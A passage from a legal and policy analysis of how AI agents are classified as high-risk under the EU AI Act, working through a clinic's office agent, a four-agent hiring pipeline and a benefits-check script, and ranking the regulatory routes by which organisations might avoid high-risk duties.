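| low-risk | 42% |
| unclear | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which publishes the data, warns that most of the systems come from industry, that the sample is skewed towards Germany and the EU, and that some results were unclear only because the researchers knew too little about those systems. The study also predates the Article 6(3) filter, which may have settled some of the unclear cases and created new ones.

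appliedAI's figures can't show deliberate avoidance, because the researchers did the classifying and had nothing to gain from a lenient answer. They do show how much room a provider had. If two in five systems could plausibly go either way, a provider could pick the cheaper answer each time without making an obvious mistake.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how practitioners apply the final Act. They built an online questionnaire that leads to a risk category and had 78 employees of one very large company use it, 11 under observation and 67 alone. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 mentioned the question about whether other EU product law required a third-party assessment, which is hard to answer without knowing that law in detail.

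The observed sessions are more relevant to agents because people struggled when a system had many functions or was still changing, which is usually true of general agents. Several also misread the question about banned practices, because they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. That error makes a classification too strict, so mistakes don't always favour the company. Of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool to classify systems on their own.

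Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether two people would classify the same system the same way. The 46 people who reported no difficulty may have been correct or may have missed a problem. The researchers finished collecting data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

A larger project, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified the riskiest use of each of 628 German AI start-ups, using legal expertise, language models and manual checks. The results can help estimate where the Act's duties will fall. But one team applied one method throughout, so the results don't show whether the start-ups would have classified themselves the same way.

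A direct test would be to have several lawyers, companies and language models classify the same agents, then compare their answers. No such study of the final Act seems to exist yet. The comparison would need to account for chance agreement. If two assessors each call 20% of systems high-risk at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). To test for avoidance, the study would also need to compare the answers of people who stand to lose from a high-risk label with those of people who don't.

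### What medical marketing reveals

For medical devices, researchers can instead compare what a company told its regulator with what it told its customers. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) makes this comparison for devices that received 510(k) clearance from the FDA between November 2021 and March 2022. To get this clearance, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The researchers read the public summaries of about 1,100 clearances and found 119 devices with significant software.

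| Result | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| marketing and summary agreed | 96 | 80.7% |
| marketing hinted at AI with words like "smart"; summary did not mention it | 8 | 6.7% |
| marketing used AI terms; summary did not mention AI | 15 | 12.6% |

One device in the last group was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its advertising mentioned "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", while the FDA summary referred to an algorithm but not to AI.

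A company could have played down its AI to get an easier review. Or it could have exaggerated the AI to sell more devices, which would be misleading advertising but not an escape from oversight. The public summary is also much shorter than the application, so the FDA may have known about software that the summary leaves out. Clark and colleagues didn't examine motives and said they weren't suggesting the devices were unsafe. Their criteria were rather broad, since a web page that used the word "algorithm" could count as a claim of AI.

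All 119 devices had gone through FDA clearance, so the study doesn't measure how many products avoid review altogether. Its method would still work well for agents. Anyone can compare a provider's register entry with its advertising, and if roughly one in five didn't match, an authority would have a manageable list to investigate.

### What agent developers publish

For agents already in use, much of the evidence is not public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, collected information on 30 widely used agents, including their legal terms, capabilities, autonomy, evaluation and safety. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

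These gaps leave outsiders without test reports, which can reveal a purpose that the advertising leaves out. A safety report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because the agent's seller may have added tools that the model's maker never tested. The developers may still have run the tests and classified their agents correctly, and the Act doesn't require most of them to publish such results.

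Responsibility is even harder to establish from public pages. For example, the employer's own IT department may have connected the agent to the applicant database, which no index of products will cover.

### Four signs of a weak classification

If an agent's terms exclude hiring but a page on the provider's website shows the agent shortlisting nurses, the page could override the exclusion under the Commission's draft. But the page may predate the exclusion, or a reseller may have made up the example. Checking when the page was written and by whom usually settles this. An outsider can compare archived copies of the page with the date of the exclusion, tell the provider about the contradiction and see how long the page stays up. An authority can ask for more information, such as whether sales staff earned commission on contracts with recruitment departments.

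Approval steps that never produce a rejection are more ambiguous. A recruiter who approves 300 proposals in a row may be clicking without looking, or the agent may simply be good. Having someone else recheck a random sample of the proposals can help distinguish the two. If 2% of them are wrong, the chance that a run of 300 contained no mistakes is about 0.2% (0.98^300), so the recruiter almost certainly missed some. If the recheck finds no errors, the unbroken run is very weak evidence that the recruiter isn't looking. The run matters only where the classification depends on human review, as it can in California but not for an agent that profiles people in the EU.

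A provider may also state a narrower purpose than the agent's tools allow. Nannini and colleagues list the systems that common kinds of agent connect to, which an outsider can compare with a given agent's tools. Recruitment agents typically use applicant-tracking software such as Workday or Greenhouse, along with a calendar and email. A "meeting assistant" needs the calendar, but it is hard to see why it needs permission to change an applicant's status in Greenhouse.

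An agent may have a permission it doesn't need because software suppliers often bundle permissions, and the developer may have accepted the whole bundle to get one function. Logs will show whether the agent ever used the extra permission, and the provider's prompts and tests will show whether anyone planned for it to do so. A customer can also switch the permission off for a month. If nobody notices, the agent didn't need it, but if recruiters complain that their shortlists have stopped, the provider's stated purpose was incomplete.

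The remaining sign is a log that shows other uses. Suppose an authority draws 500 sessions at random from an office agent's logs and finds that the agent ranked job applicants in 15 of them. That is 3%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points, so a million sessions a month would include roughly 15,000 to 45,000 such sessions. But customers' behaviour doesn't define the intended purpose under EU law, and a few customers may have ignored clear terms. The provider may not have known about this use, because contracts with businesses often stop it from reading their sessions.

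If all 15 sessions came from one customer, misuse is the likelier explanation, whereas sessions from 15 different customers suggest that something about the product encourages the use. What the provider did after learning of the sessions is better evidence. If it warned those customers or closed their accounts, it treated hiring as a breach of its terms, and the authority should look at the customers, who may have become providers themselves. If it added a "compare candidates" button, it adopted hiring as a use of its product.

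## Three agents classified step by step

The three agents are hypothetical, but companies already sell software with most of their functions. Each result has a confidence, which is the estimated chance that an EU court would agree with it if the high-risk rules already applied. These figures are judgements, and each assumes that the earlier steps came out as described.

### A clinic's office agent that starts ranking patients

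A clinic with six doctors subscribes to a general office agent. The practice manager connects it to the inbox and appointment calendar, and tells it to answer routine questions, book appointments and pass anything else to reception. Nannini and colleagues list similar functions for ordinary customer service agents, including escalating queries and scheduling callbacks. Escalating a query in a clinic can mean judging whose symptoms are urgent, whereas in a shop it usually means passing on an angry customer.

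After a few weeks, the agent is sorting the whole inbox by urgency. The clinic gets 200 messages a day and reception deals with about 120, starting at the top, so the rest wait until the next day. One morning a mother writes that her son is tired, always thirsty and losing weight. These can be signs of type 1 diabetes, which can become life-threatening within days. The agent ranks her message 140th, so it waits until the next day.

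The seller can first argue that it supplied only an assistant, and that the inbox, the calendar and whatever happens between them belong to the clinic. An authority would answer that the ranking and the booking are parts of one system, because the ranking affects who gets the next appointment. The authority should win this argument (85%). The seller could also argue that the agent isn't an AI system because it only sorts messages, as any email program does. That would almost certainly fail (98%), because a language model reads the messages and chooses their order.

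The seller has a much stronger argument about purpose. If its terms, manual and advertising all exclude medical use, the seller didn't intend the agent to rank patients. In the first weeks the clinic didn't either, because nobody had asked for a ranking. The boy is already waiting at this point, but the agent is probably not yet high-risk (70%). An authority could argue that anyone who lets an agent read patients' messages should expect something like this, but the draft guidelines treat foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose.

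The legal position changes when the practice manager notices the ranking and tells reception to work through it. The clinic has now adopted a use that involves comparing patients' symptoms with medical knowledge, which is probably a medical purpose (80%). Guidance from the EU's group of national device authorities puts most diagnostic software in class IIa or higher (MDCG, 2021), which would make the ranking high-risk.

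The clinic's best argument against a high-risk classification is that it made the device for its own patients, but this argument probably fails (85%). MDCG (2025) lists in-house devices as not high-risk when they properly qualify for an exemption, and the clinic hasn't met the exemption's conditions.

An authority could also rely on Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. In its draft, the European Commission counts tools that prioritise patients in emergency departments and chatbots that sort people contacting a mental health crisis service, but not tools that schedule medical appointments. It draws the meaning of an emergency service from EU telecoms law, which refers to services that a member state recognises as giving immediate help, for instance when lives are in danger. An ordinary clinic can therefore probably stay out of this category (70%), but a hospital's emergency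 department could not. The Commission's emergency department example is a tool that makes no clinical assessment, and a tool that makes one is likely to be a medical device.

The clinic will also say that a nurse reads the messages and decides what to do, but the nurse didn't read message 140 that day. Even if the nurse had read it, this argument wouldn't help in the EU (95%), because class IIa covers software that informs such decisions and the Article 6(3) filter isn't available for regulated products.

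If the seller's exclusions are consistent, the clinic is probably the provider (75%). But if the seller's website has a page about "taming your practice's inbox", the seller may have been the provider from the start. Nannini and colleagues advise sellers of general agent platforms either to restrict high-risk uses through both contract terms and technical limits, or to design for the most demanding misuse they can foresee. An office agent that blocks connections to patient records would be a fairly convincing example of the first approach.

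The probability that the adopted ranking is high-risk is about 67%, the product of the confidences that it meets the definition (0.98), that it has a medical purpose (0.80) and that the in-house exemption fails (0.85). The emergency route might raise this slightly.

Other laws apply from the first day, however the agent is classified. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority published guidance in February 2026 that includes a "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not handle untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and take actions that affect people all at the same time. The clinic's agent does all three when it books an appointment.

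In the United States, a ranking that showed a nurse the reasons for each position could qualify for the exemption for clinical decision support. The exemption would not cover messages that need an answer within minutes, or a list that goes to receptionists, who aren't health care professionals. The ranking in this example is therefore probably a medical device there too (65%).

### Four hiring agents and one recruiter

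A company gets 1,000 applications for ten jobs as accountants. It buys four agents from four vendors and connects them:

- a reader turns CVs into structured records;
- a checker looks up each applicant's professional licence in an official register;
- a ranker scores all 1,000 applicants and picks 50;
- a scheduler books interviews with the people the recruiter approves and sends rejections to the rest.

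The recruiter reads the 50 applications and approves the list. The company rejects the other 950 applicants without anyone having read their applications.

Three of the four vendors can cite an official example in their favour. The European Commission's page of hiring examples lists organising CVs in a searchable database, verifying professional accreditations and scheduling interviews as tasks that qualify for the filter.

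| Agent | Vendor's best argument | Regulator's best answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | it only organises information | the ranker scores what it extracts | exempt if used alone (80%), but not here (75%) |
| Checker | it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | the ranker marks people down for "not confirmed" | exempt if used alone (80%), but not here (75%) |
| Ranker | a recruiter can change the list | its scores largely determine the list, and it profiles people | high-risk (95%) |
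| Scheduler | it acts only after the recruiter has chosen | it sends the 950 rejections | exempt (75%) |

Whether the checker is exempt can depend on what happens to its result. In the Commission's example, HR or legal staff follow up any problem with an accreditation. Suppose an applicant changed her surname when she married and the register still has her old one. A person would probably sort this out with a phone call. In the pipeline, the checker returns "not confirmed", the ranker treats her as unlicensed, and the scheduler rejects her.

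The vendors of the reader and the checker may not know that this chain exists, and they will say that they never designed it. An authority would answer with the whole-system rule. In DLA Piper's reading of the draft, a tool is more likely to be high-risk if it produces outputs about individuals, contributes to a substantive decision and operates in the same decision context. The reader and the checker meet all three conditions once the ranker uses their results. Even if the checker is an ordinary database lookup with no AI, it would still be a component of the larger system.

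Assessing the chain as a whole matters in practice because errors add up across the agents. If the reader gets a fact wrong for 2% of applicants and the checker for 1%, and the mistakes are independent, then about 3% of applicants (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or roughly 30 of the 1,000, reach the ranker with at least one wrong fact. The two vendors can still truthfully advertise accuracies of 98% and 99%.

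The definition and the purpose are hardly in doubt here, because a language model does the ranking (98%) and all four vendors sell to recruiters. The company's best remaining argument is that a recruiter approves the output, but this should fail (97%). The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, a ranking tool whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations, and classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are still a primary input.

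The recruiter could check whether the ranker works by reading a random 100 of the 950 rejected applications, which would take five hours at three minutes each. If five of those 100 applicants deserved an interview, then about 48 of all 950 rejected applicants probably did too, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 105. This check wouldn't change the classification.

The ranker's vendor is clearly the provider of the ranker (95%). The provider of the whole chain is much less clear. The company can argue that it used four products as their makers intended. An authority can argue that the company alone decided to feed one product's output into the next and put the result into service for its own use. The authority has a slightly better case (55%), but the Commission's promised guidelines on the value chain could settle the question either way.

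The European Commission encourages buyers to check a claimed exemption in the EU database. A careful company would also ask who the reader agent's vendor, in its assessment, assumed would use the records: people searching them or another agent scoring them.

Whether American hiring laws apply depends on how the employer uses the software's output, so having four vendors makes little difference. The output was decisive for the 950 people nobody reviewed, so New York City, California and Colorado would each probably cover an employer within their jurisdiction (85%). If the recruiter instead spent about 50 hours reading all 1,000 applications and weighed the ranking against everything else, the company might avoid California's rules on automated decisions (65%), but the ranker would still be high-risk in the EU.

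### A benefits check with no model left in it

Officials at a city office that pays housing allowances give a coding agent the regulation and 8,000 past decisions, and ask for a program that checks new claims. The agent writes 300 lines of code. Most of them encode rules from the regulation, such as the income limit for a family of four, but twelve rules come from patterns in the past decisions. One of these holds back a claim if the applicant has moved more than twice in 18 months.

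The officials read the script, approve it and cancel their subscription to the coding agent. The script now runs every night without a model. The office pays the claims that pass, and a case handler looks at the rest.

The office will say that the script is the whole system, and it is probably right (85%). The draft suggests finding a system's boundaries by describing its components, objectives, inputs, outputs and connections to other systems, and the coding agent is no longer connected to the script. An authority can accept this and still ask how the script got its rules.

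As with the lender's script, the case depends on whether this script counts as an AI system. The office can point out that officials approved every line, and that the European Commission says in the draft that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act. The authority will point to the twelve rules that the agent derived from data. The authority has the better reading (60%), but no court has tested it. If the agent had only translated the regulation into code, the office would probably win (85%).

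Each of the twelve rules can hold back a claim by itself, even if they are, as the office might add, a tiny part of the program. If they stop 400 claims a year that meet every condition in the regulation, 400 households wait for their money because of patterns that no official chose as grounds for delay.

The office can argue that the script's purpose falls outside Annex III because the script makes no final decision about eligibility. An authority would reply that Annex III covers systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, even if a person later grants or refuses the claim. The authority should win this point (95%).

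The office's best argument for the filter is a draft example in which a visa tool that finds incomplete forms and has them returned could be exempt, but moving house doesn't make a form incomplete. The European Commission also describes a system that flags sickness benefit claims for a case handler to investigate, and calls it high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The filter should therefore fail (90%).

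If the script is high-risk, the office is both provider and deployer, because it had the script made for its own use (90%). The coding agent's maker can fairly say that it sold a programming tool. The script would still be high-risk if a contractor ran it, since Annex III also covers systems used on behalf of public authorities. The grace period for older systems would protect the office only until August 2030.

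Each of the three steps favours the regulator, but the chance that the script is high-risk is only about 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 51%.

If the office successfully argues that its script is not an AI system, it could also put itself at a disadvantage. In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union gave providers and deployers of AI systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The office couldn't rely on that provision to check whether the rule about moving house mostly affects one ethnic group, and would need another basis in data protection law.

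Under Colorado's new law, which covers public benefits, it would matter much less who wrote the script's rules. If the law applies to whoever runs the script, it probably covers the script (65%), although the office could try to rely on the draft regulations' allowance for fixed cut-offs.

### What would reverse each result

| Agent | Deciding test | Likely result in the EU | Change that would reverse it |
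|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's office agent | purpose: the clinic adopts the ranking | high-risk (67%), probably with the clinic as provider | the agent lists messages in order of arrival |
| Hiring pipeline | the ranker evaluates people, so approval doesn't help | ranker high-risk (95%); reader and checker included (75%) | the recruiter chooses from all 1,000 applications first, and agents only do clerical work |
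| Benefits script | inference: who defined the rules | high-risk (51%) | officials delete the twelve rules that came from data |

Each of the three changes has a drawback. The clinic would lose a ranking that may help it find some emergencies sooner than a list in order of arrival would. The company would have to pay for about 50 hours of reading. The benefits office would lose rules that may catch some fraud, but it could keep the rest of the script.

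### Which routes out of oversight are likely to work

These routes are in order of how likely an organisation relying on each one is to avoid the high-risk duties. Unless stated otherwise, the predictions run to the end of 2029, two years after the rules for listed uses start to apply.

1. The customer becomes the provider and nobody notices (85%). This isn't a legal argument, and it works because nobody has to make one. The company with four hiring agents may never ask whether it is the provider of the whole chain. Prediction: fewer than 100 employers will have registered a recruitment agent that they assembled or adapted themselves. Anyone will be able to check this in the public register.

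2. The seller of a general agent excludes the sensitive use in everything it publishes (75%). This protects the seller but not its customer. It also has a commercial cost, since DLA Piper notes that many sellers now promote their general tools for recruitment and public-sector decisions. Prediction: no authority will have imposed high-risk duties on a seller whose exclusions were consistent. One such order would refute this.

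3. The provider uses the filter for an agent that does only clerical work (65%). The scheduler has a good claim, but agents tend to acquire new functions, and one of these could cost it the exemption. Prediction: the register will contain at least 50 recruitment products that claim the filter, and authorities will have publicly reclassified fewer than five of them.

4. An organisation has an agent derive rules from data and then runs them as a script (40%). The chance is much higher if people chose the rules and the agent only wrote the code. Prediction: the first EU court or authority to publish a decision on a script with rules derived from data will treat it as an AI system. A decision the other way would make this route very popular with lenders and benefits offices.

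5. The provider or employer divides the work among several agents (20%). This may help the vendor of a minor part, but one of the agents still has to rank the applicants. Prediction: the Commission's final guidelines will keep the rule that linked systems can count as one. If the Commission drops the rule, this route should move up the list.

6. A person approves the result (5% in the EU). The chance is considerably better in California if that person really analyses each application. Prediction: no EU court or authority will have accepted a recruiter's approval of a shortlist as sufficient reason to exempt the agent that ranked the applicants.

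7. The provider denies that its agent is an AI system (2%). Prediction: no EU court will have held that software falls outside Article 3(1) when a language model chooses its next step.
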